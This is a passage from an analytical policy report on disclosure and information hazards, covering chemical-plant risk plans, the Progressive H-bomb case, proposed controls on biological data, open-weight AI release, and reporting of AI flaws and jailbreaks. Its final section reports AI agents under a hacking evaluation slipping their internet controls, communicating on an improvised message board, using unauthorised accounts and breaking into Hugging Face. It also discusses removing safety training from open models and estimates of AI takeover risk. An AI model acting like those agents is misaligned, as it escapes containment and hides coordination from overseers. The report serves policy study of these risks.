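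When the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, exploded in March 2026, its plan was no longer on the EPA's website. Chernila and Pacenza, who work with a network that monitors government environmental data, write that this left neighbours and first responders without essential information. That is probably true of the neighbours, who would have had to visit a reading room, file a formal request or ask the company. The claim is less convincing for firefighters, because the 1999 law lets state and local officials obtain even the worst-case scenarios for official use. A fire department that hadn't asked beforehand would have had nothing to consult, but Chernila and Pacenza don't show that the missing plan changed the response.

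Their own comment links to a copy of a Texas plant's plan that the network had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub. Closing the tool therefore probably did more to stop honest users than attackers, since a determined attacker could find such an archive and most residents wouldn't know it existed.

In February 2026 the EPA proposed a tool with no map that people could search only by county or plant name, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). The tool would leave out worst-case scenarios. The proposal would also cancel a requirement that plants give hazard information to members of the public who ask for it. Unless that requirement is cancelled, plants have to comply by 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). The EPA expected to issue a final rule in late 2026. Removing the map would do little for security, because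 anyone can look up plants county by county and draw a new one.

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, supports tighter limits, arguing that too much transparency can harm national security. But the EPA says it knows of no new data linking public access to these plans with more crime. That isn't strong evidence that public access is safe, since the worst-case scenarios were never freely available online. Still, the EPA's proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), seems inconsistent in how it treats missing data. It would remove safety duties because no specific data show that they reduce accidents, but it would restrict information without data showing that openness causes attacks.

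### Nuclear secrets and *The Progressive*

US law treats information on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call this "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government doesn't have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it.

The government relied on this theory in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the idea together from public sources and interviews. The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public (The Press, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, 1979). But Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March, giving a small chance of catastrophe more weight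 than a certain loss of press freedom. A Macmillan textbook quotes his fear that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The lawsuit then made the secret harder to keep. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn identifying published sources that revealed it. According to Parker's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (2009), the Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. By classifying the letter, the department also signaled to readers that those sources were worth reading. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed that letter in full on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

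The magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, counts more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts in the court record that stated at least one of the disputed ideas. Officials suspected that someone had also leaked material from the government's secret court filings, according to a 1979 press report, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*.

The case shows how hard it is to protect a general principle that many physicists can work out. It doesn't show that nuclear secrecy was useless, because none of the articles contained the precise technical details of a weapon. Only a small number of people in guarded laboratories know those details, and they accept limits on publication when they take the job. A bomb-maker also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments control separately. It is hard to tell how much of the protection comes from secrecy and how much from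 the shortage of material.

### The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels

Some biologists think that guarding hazardous data could limit the risks of AI much as guarding plutonium limits the spread of nuclear weapons, although biology itself has no equivalent material. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (February 2026). More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The following table describes the levels in general terms.

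| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
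| 4 | How altered viruses could be more dangerous to people than known natural ones | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0, though Bloomfield and colleagues give no percentage. The rules would cover only new data and would apply to private laboratories as well as those with government funding. An independent board would write the definitions, and researchers would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. These provisions address some of the delay and excessive caution of earlier systems, but they would work only with enough staff.

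The proposal borrows from the rules that protect human genetic data. For data at the upper levels, scientists would use a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and can take away only results that have passed a check. Researchers in England already study patients' health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop users from removing the parameters of models trained there.

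The comparison with privacy has limits. A hospital can remove patients' names and keep much of the scientific value of their records, but the dangerous part of a virus study may be the part researchers need. A leaked patient record mainly harms the patient and perhaps relatives, while a leak of data on a pandemic virus could endanger anyone.

### Whether leaving data out works

The argument for controlling data is that biological AI models learn from it, much as chatbots learn from text. Computing power and model code are widely available, but measuring what a virus does requires a laboratory, money and skill. According to the notes to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with two of the proposal's authors, laboratories in the United States produce most of the high-level data. Regulators would therefore have fewer places to watch than if they tried to control everyone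 who can train a model.

Two experiments support the idea that leaving hazardous data out of training can limit what a model can do. The developers of ESM3, a model of proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and it did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses.

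Some of the proposal's authors tested whether this lasts by giving Evo 2 extra training on viruses that infect people. They measured its perplexity, which is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct unit at position $i$ in a sequence of $N$ units. A model that guesses randomly among the four units of a genome has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect one has a perplexity of 1. The extra training lowered Evo 2's perplexity on human viruses it had not seen. It also made the model better at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 would escape immunity.

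This is evidence that the data matter, but also that excluding them gives little lasting protection when both the model and the excluded data are public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar weakness in open-weight models, where extra training has removed safeguards and recovered hazardous information. The protection should last longer if a company keeps its model on its own servers or if outsiders can't get the excluded data.

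New rules can't withdraw the viral genomes already in GenBank, so the proposal would help most if future laboratory measurements improve models much more than existing sequences do. Bloomfield and colleagues assume this, but they acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If such models keep improving, controls on new measurements will achieve less. The tests measure prediction, so a better score doesn't mean that someone could make a dangerous virus.

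### The objection from open science

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, praises the proposal but raises the question of how it would have worked early in the pandemic. The question is reasonable because level 1 includes the genomes of viruses that infect people. It would therefore include a new coronavirus genome, even one from an ordinary patient sample.

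Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But the Charité team's Covid-19 test began with sequences from related viruses that were not causing one. The proposal would leave those sequences open, but similar ones collected in future could fall under level 1. A registration process of a few minutes would hardly matter, but a wait of months, as with some NIH committees, could delay a two-day job past the start of an epidemic. To prevent this, the exemption would have to cover a pathogen's relatives and begin before officials are sure they face an outbreak.

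Small laboratories may also struggle with the cost, because a research environment for training AI needs expensive computers as well as security staff. Under the proposal, Congress would fund a shared environment and users would pay its running costs. Unless other countries adopt similar rules, researchers could post the same kind of data from there.

### Which data suit controlled access

Controls have worked best for the engineering details of nuclear weapons. Officials can easily define those details, a few laboratories hold them, and almost nobody needs them for ordinary work. Worst-case chemical scenarios are also easy to define, and the EPA holds them all. But about half the population has a personal reason to look at one, so controls suited to weapons designs exclude too many honest users.

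Data at levels 3 and 4 are fairly similar to the nuclear case, if the board can define those levels clearly, because producing the data requires specialised experiments and few doctors or public health officials would need the raw files. Level 1 data are different because laboratories worldwide produce viral genomes, many are already public, and health officials use new ones to track outbreaks. Governments that adopt the proposal would do better to start with the top two levels and leave routine genomes open.

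## Releasing AI models and research: where the precedents hold and fail

When a researcher reports a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker writes a patch and users install it. After a developer releases an AI model, the people who need protection may have nothing to do with the model. If criminals use it to find flaws in browsers, the browser makers have to fix those flaws. If someone uses it for help with a dangerous virus, the defence depends on DNA manufacturers that screen their orders, on doctors and on public health agencies. In both cases the model is more like the tools Hobbs used than the lock he picked, and its developer can't supply the fix.

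### What a developer can take back

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. This lets the developer watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). For example, customers lost access to two versions of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

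The developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options when the model is released. Anyone with a copy can run it in private, pass it on and remove its safeguards. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its performance, according to *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further for a harmless purpose.

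Neither software vendors nor developers who release model weights can recall old copies. Most software users want the corrected version, but a criminal with a model that lacks safeguards has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

Leaving hazardous data out of training gives limited protection, as the experiments with Evo 2 showed. The developers of its predecessor, Evo, had left out the same kinds of virus. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* notes that less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect people. Those viruses are harmless and useful in gene therapy, but the case shows how quickly others can add the kind of data a developer left out.

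A published research method is as hard to withdraw as published model weights, but using it takes more resources. A paper on a better way to train models mainly helps organisations with large computing budgets, whereas people who use published weights avoid the cost of training.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to borrow from security practice. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It first published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It cited the debates about responsible publication in biotechnology and computer security. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and in the meantime gave outside researchers early access to study possible misuse.

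This resembled an embargo, except that no vendor was preparing a fix. The closest thing to a fix was a program that detected about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI thought it too unreliable to use on its own. The delay was also useful only while nobody else trained a similar model. In August two young researchers published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

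By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought it had exaggerated the danger, and they were probably right about GPT-2, since the copy had been available for more than two months without obvious harm. Because there was no obvious harm, the episode can't show whether a staged release would protect people from a more dangerous model. It did show that a developer can use the pauses between stages to look for problems, and that a determined outsider may end the delay within about six months by copying the model.

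### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk compared with existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of this method. The table is this report's own application of those steps to the earlier tests in which an open-weight model turned Firefox's security fixes into exploits.

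| Step | Exploits built from browser patches |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Criminals without expert programmers attack people who haven't updated their browsers |
| Assess the existing risk | Experts can already build such exploits, and so can some closed models |
| Assess existing defences | Browsers update automatically, and developers of closed models can block some users |
| Look for evidence of added risk | The tests succeeded cheaply, but the available attack records end before the model's release |
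| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Browser makers can keep fixes private until release and ship them faster |
| State the uncertainties | Nobody knows how many criminals lacked only the skill |

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish how much open models add to the existing risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also found that people who disagreed about the danger had often studied different steps in assessing the risk and made different assumptions.

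How much risk a release appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. If developers compare each new model with the last open one, every release may seem to add little. But ten releases that each make attacks 10% more likely to succeed would together raise the success rate to about 2.6 times its original level. Comparing each model with a world without open models avoids this problem, but it attributes risks that others created to the latest developer. A government setting a rule for the whole industry should look at the cumulative change.

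The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted the idea of marginal risk but warned that current models' abilities were a poor guide to the near future. Several small studies had found no statistically significant benefit from AI in planning biological attacks. But in one of them, experts using GPT-4 scored better on all five measures, and none had tested a model trained specifically on relevant biology.

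### The NTIA report and its successors

NTIA also assessed open models by their marginal risk in 2024. It found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and it called the added risk of cyberattacks uncertain. It recommended that the government monitor the risks instead of restricting open weights then. That recommendation was reasonable given the evidence available, but the Firefox tests have since weakened NTIA's suggestion that open models might only continue an existing trend in hacking tools.

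President Biden had commissioned the report in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August officials showed companies a framework for these tests. The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models. Participation is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026).

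Exempting open-weight models is hard to defend if the concern is reversibility, since a company can withdraw a hosted model if testers missed something but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The exemption makes more sense if officials mainly want early warning, because closed models usually reach new abilities first. A voluntary review of American models would also miss the strongest open-weight models, which come from China. Xinhua reports that an exempt model might still face review if its abilities improved sharply.

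### How long defenders have

Closed models tend to be ahead of open-weight ones, so defenders get some notice of what attackers will later be able to download. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared models on its general capability index. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. CAISI (2026), which tests AI models for the US government, assessed GLM-5.2 separately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an October result for GLM-5.3, the model used in the Firefox tests.

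| Assessment | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capabilities | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capabilities of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
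| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in longer simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

According to AISI, the cyber lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It may have narrowed since then, or it may only look narrower on some tests. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. Its simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the attack.

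AISI also warned that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on one test within five months. Anthropic's researchers got working exploits from GLM-5.3 in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and stands to gain commercially from concern about open weights, but Epoch AI's Firefox tests point in the same direction.

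A few more months between the release of a closed model and an equally capable open one can make a large difference to software users. Suppose defenders need 60 days to find and fix a flaw with the closed model, and half the remaining unpatched machines then install the update every 27 days. About 21% of machines would still be unpatched when attackers got the open model after a four-month lag, compared with only about 2% after seven months.

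Most defenders have less time than this, because the lag starts at the closed model's release and they may not have access to that model. For example, only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Many companies also install updates much more slowly.

Hardware requirements can further delay some attackers. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*), far more than a home computer has. But criminals can rent larger machines, and Epoch AI has found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. Running costs are a weak barrier. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

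The same lag would be much too short for most biological defences. Even Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took nearly a year, and the Microsoft team's work on DNA-order screening took about two years. AISI also cautions that its cyber results can't show how far behind open models are in other fields.

### Whether someone else will release it anyway

Several companies publish strong open-weight models, so a developer can often argue that a rival will soon release something similar. This is like the rediscovery of a software flaw, except that a criminal who rediscovers a flaw can use it, while a second company that trains an equally capable model may keep it behind safeguards. Criminals can get that model's weights only if the company releases them openly or someone steals them.

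Suppose an open model brings benefits worth $b$ and does harm worth $h$ each month, and a rival will publish an equivalent in $\Delta$ months. Releasing now then changes the total by

$$(b-h)\Delta.$$

If a rival is only a month behind, the decision whether to release matters less, but a harmful release still does harm. The argument that somebody else will release anyway is therefore more a reason for indifference than a reason to release. The extra month may also be useful, because defenders can install patches during it. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a rule for the whole field applies here too.

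Publishing a training method usually adds less to what rivals would learn anyway. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, describes most AI companies as "very leaky". It argues that open weights can do additional harm if outsiders can infer substantial new training methods from them. By the same reasoning, publishing a paper on such a method is riskiest when the advance is large and competitors don't know it.

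### What defenders gain

Defenders sometimes need a model without the safeguards of a hosted service. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models in 2026, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Investigators can be hard to distinguish from attackers on a hosted service because both may ask about the same malicious code. Vetting investigators in advance could solve this problem, but a company that waits until it is attacked may not have time to apply.

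Open weights also let a hospital or bank analyse sensitive data without sending it to another company. They let outside researchers study a model's internal workings and check its developer's safety claims. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions endanger innovation and liberty more than open models endanger security, partly because officials could more easily interfere with access to information if everyone depended on a few hosted services.

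Some of these benefits don't require the most capable models to be open. The Johns Hopkins researchers pointed out that developers could let safety experts test closed systems. A reader who commented on the 2025 post saw little sign that safety researchers were using the largest open models, and thought they mostly worked with smaller ones. If that is still true, publishing small models would preserve much of the research benefit, but it would be less useful to a company that needed a highly capable model to investigate a break-in.

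Published methods give researchers some of the same benefits, because they can repeat an experiment or build a defence from a paper. But a paper doesn't let them inspect the particular model that other people are using.

### The worst case in biology

Most cyberattacks do limited damage and defenders can learn from each one, whereas a pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone had time to learn much. The 2025 post estimates that publishing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. It assumes such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, and it puts Covid-19's death toll at about 30 million. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 requires a larger increase or some much deadlier pandemics.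 The post calls its estimate very uncertain.

Despite this toll, its author thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm, because open weights could help researchers prevent an even larger disaster in which people lose control of much more powerful AI. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Someone who thought it much less likely, or doubted that open weights would do much to prevent it, could accept the same estimate of deaths and oppose release. The author also says the benefits of release would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models, which makes controlled access a plausible alternative.

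### The laboratory trial

The best direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners in biology comes from a randomised trial of 153 people, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who had used AI, and independent judges assessed the results. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

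Those percentages correspond to about four successes out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. If AI had doubled a 6.6% success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

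The trial is less informative about later models. CAISI judges the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, so anyone can now download a newer model than those tested. Newer models might give better advice, though a higher score on a written test doesn't necessarily mean that a beginner will do better in the laboratory. The trial also tested novices, while the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" may be trained biologists who need help with only one part of a project. A government deciding on a new model would need another trial with current systems and, ideally, more experienced participants.

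### Tiered and delayed release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to widen access in stages rather than simply choose between open and closed, and to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. A developer could start with internal tests, then let vetted defenders use the model, then offer a hosted version to the public. These steps are all reversible, unlike publishing the weights, which the developer might do later.

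Z.ai tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. In The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the AI governance researcher Gabriel Wagner said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay.

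Two weeks was probably too short to protect many users. At the update speed in the earlier example, even a patch released on the first day would have reached only about 30% of machines in that time. Z.ai also used the two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Anthropic's researchers later weakened the model's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities. Giving defenders early access was probably more useful, because they could keep the patches they made with the model.

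The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American developers publish capable open-weight models on a more regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, they would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats. A predictable release date would help defenders prepare, much as a disclosure deadline does. But evaluators might approve a risky model to meet the schedule, so they would need the authority to delay a release.

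Any delay is less useful if another developer ignores it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still use export controls after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. US officials have considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A disclosure rule might discourage businesses from using these models, but it wouldn't affect a criminal who had downloaded a copy.

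### Which precedent fits which risk

Software security is the best guide to cyber misuse of AI models. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, vendors can usually fix them, and researchers will eventually be able to tell from attack records whether a release did harm. The comparison supports giving defenders access first and publishing weights after they have had time to install fixes. The comparison is imperfect because a researcher normally reports one flaw to one vendor, whereas a model may help people find flaws in thousands of products at once. Some of those products will have no vendor to fix them, or will belong to people who never update them.

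Research on dangerous pathogens is a better guide to biological misuse than software security is. Defences may take years to develop, few people have a legitimate need for the most hazardous abilities, and a lack of past incidents is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. These are reasons to assess a model's biological abilities before release and to withhold the weights if the model could seriously help an attacker. A model could be more useful to an attacker than a paper because it can answer follow-up questions, although the laboratory trial found no clear benefit for beginners in 2025.

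Journal editors can remove a dangerous method and publish the rest of a paper. A developer can try something similar by leaving hazardous virology data out of training, which might halve the risk or cut it to a third, according to a guess in the 2025 post. But one set of weights can contain both cyber and biological abilities. If a model could also help someone start a pandemic, delaying its release until software flaws are patched would not make the release safe.

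## Reporting flaws, dangerous capabilities and incidents in AI systems

A company that keeps a model's weights private still has other things to disclose. Outsiders may find faults in the model, its developer may discover that it has a dangerous ability, or the model may cause damage during a test that nobody outside the company knows about. Software companies have handled reports of faults for decades, but AI developers can adopt only some of their practices.

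### How an AI flaw differs from a software vulnerability

A programmer can usually reproduce a software vulnerability by giving the program the same input again. An AI model's output is partly random, so the same request may get a harmful answer one day and a harmless one the next. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. A developer who tries such a request 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may dismiss a report of the problem. If users make a million of these requests a day, about 1,000 of them get the dangerous advice.

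It is just as hard to tell whether a fix has worked. If further training cuts the rate to one in 10,000, about 100 users a day still get the bad advice. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, the developer would need about 30,000 tries without a failure. Software patches can be incomplete too, but testers can normally show that a particular exploit no longer works.

Longpre and colleagues point out that users often can't tell which version of a hosted model they are using. After the developer changes the model, someone reporting a flaw may be unable to show that it ever existed. The CVE list contains some vulnerabilities in machine-learning software but offers little precedent for faults in a model's behaviour. No other body assigns AI flaws ID numbers that everyone uses, or decides who needs to hear about them.

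The same flaw may also affect several companies' models, because they train similar models on similar data. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), the researcher Ruth Appel calls such flaws "transferable". When software products share a faulty component, their makers can look up which versions contain it, but AI developers have to test each model to find out whether it has the flaw.

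The developer of a hosted model can at least correct it for every customer at once, so users have no patch to install.

### Making reports easier

In 2025, most people who found an AI flaw either emailed the developer, often without result, or complained on social media. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, proposed a standard report form with rules of good conduct for testers, a safe harbour for people who follow those rules, and a coordination centre that would pass reports to every affected developer and track the fixes.

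The safe harbour would have to cover more than software companies' promises do. A researcher can study most software on their own computer, but a hosted model's developer can end the research by closing the researcher's account. The proposal therefore asks developers not to sue or ban good-faith testers. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which had long argued for similar protection for people who study social media, supported the proposal.

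Longpre and colleagues then surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let reporters stay anonymous, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Developers wanted to know the exact model, version and product, but most forms identified the system only by the model's name.

FLARE-AI, the system they built in response, starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The other answers determine which of up to 30 fields appear, and only six are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it in a machine-readable format to any of dozens of developers,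 databases and coordinators. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default, which avoids creating a store of unfixed flaws that someone could steal.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers among them tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained about confusing terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team made changes. Earlier, the team had tried out its ideas about flaw disclosure with hundreds of testers at the hacker conference DEF CON, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. These trials suggest that experts can use the form, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

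An easier form could also bring more bad reports. If 1,000 people each sent a worthless report to 20 organisations, staff would have to reject 20,000 reports. Some of the security researchers expected many near-duplicates and suggested software that groups similar reports. Given curl's experience with its bug bounty, a system like this probably needs such software before it becomes popular.

### Reports of weak safeguards

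A jailbreak is a way around the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help, and someone who finds one has fewer places to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a serious weakness to SpaceXAI's safety address and got only an automated reply.

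OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks related to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons through bounty programmes whose members must sign a secrecy agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid members to discuss even a resolved flaw without its consent. As in many software bounty programmes, this secrecy removes the pressure to fix flaws before a disclosure deadline. It is also unclear whether a member may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

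Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking. Anyone can report one without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its hacking abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risk does.

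They propose an independent clearinghouse that would warn all affected developers at once, set a limited embargo, and publish figures on how long fixes take. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in how they treat outside testers. But the proposal closely resembles what CERT/CC already does for software.

An embargo on a jailbreak would be harder to end than an embargo on a software flaw. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, publishing the method after four have fixed it exposes the fifth. Some open-weight copies will never get the fix. For the most dangerous subjects, a reporter may therefore never be able to publish the full method safely. They could still disclose that the weakness exists, how severe it is and how long each developer took to respond, which would preserve much of the pressure to fix it.

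### Warning defenders about a dangerous capability

A developer can't simply patch a capability such as skill at hacking, and customers may want it. The people who need to act are often outside the company. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to warn them before the public hears of the capability.

Under the plan, a finder, such as the developer or an outside tester, sends evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator checks the report and passes important reports to defenders, such as agencies responsible for power networks or public health, and other AI companies. Each type of risk would have a lead agency, so that nobody could assume another office was handling it. In one of two hypothetical cases, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government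 and the company use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. In the other, an improved open-source tool helps people design pathogens, and the government tracks its progress while gradually developing countermeasures.

The cyber case is more convincing, because a few months' warning helps people who fix software much more than people who develop vaccines. A warning about an open-source tool may also arrive after people have downloaded it, in which case the government gains time only against later, more capable versions.

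Experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company worried about penalties might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one worried about losing legal protection might report too little. The plan also built on a reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. The voluntary US testing framework of August 2026 covers only part of what that duty did.

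Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a similar head start to some defenders it chose. Aspen Digital has proposed public rules that would require participants in such programmes to share lessons with others in their industry. That could help companies without early access, though it would add to the participants' costs.

### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of how companies disclose AI incidents. OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke in while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use, and the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Outsiders learned in stages what had happened.

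| Date in 2026 | Who published | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in, and users should replace their access tokens |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
| Late July | Hugging Face | Detailed technical evidence, including code |
| 26 August | OpenAI | The behaviour began in May, and staff had missed warning signs |
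| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | How the agents communicated and why they joined the attack |

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the company disclosed the break-in five days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company had closed the route the attackers used and reported the break-in to the police, but didn't yet know which model was responsible. The company was right to disclose the break-in before finding out, since users could replace their access tokens without knowing which model it was.

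OpenAI didn't know of its connection to the attack either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and they linked them to the attack on Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's announcement probably made the link easier to find, because OpenAI's investigators could compare their records with a public description of the attack.

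The longest delay was inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one team saw agents using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. A duty to report incidents to the government would have done little to shorten this delay, because the people who would have filed the report didn't yet understand the evidence.

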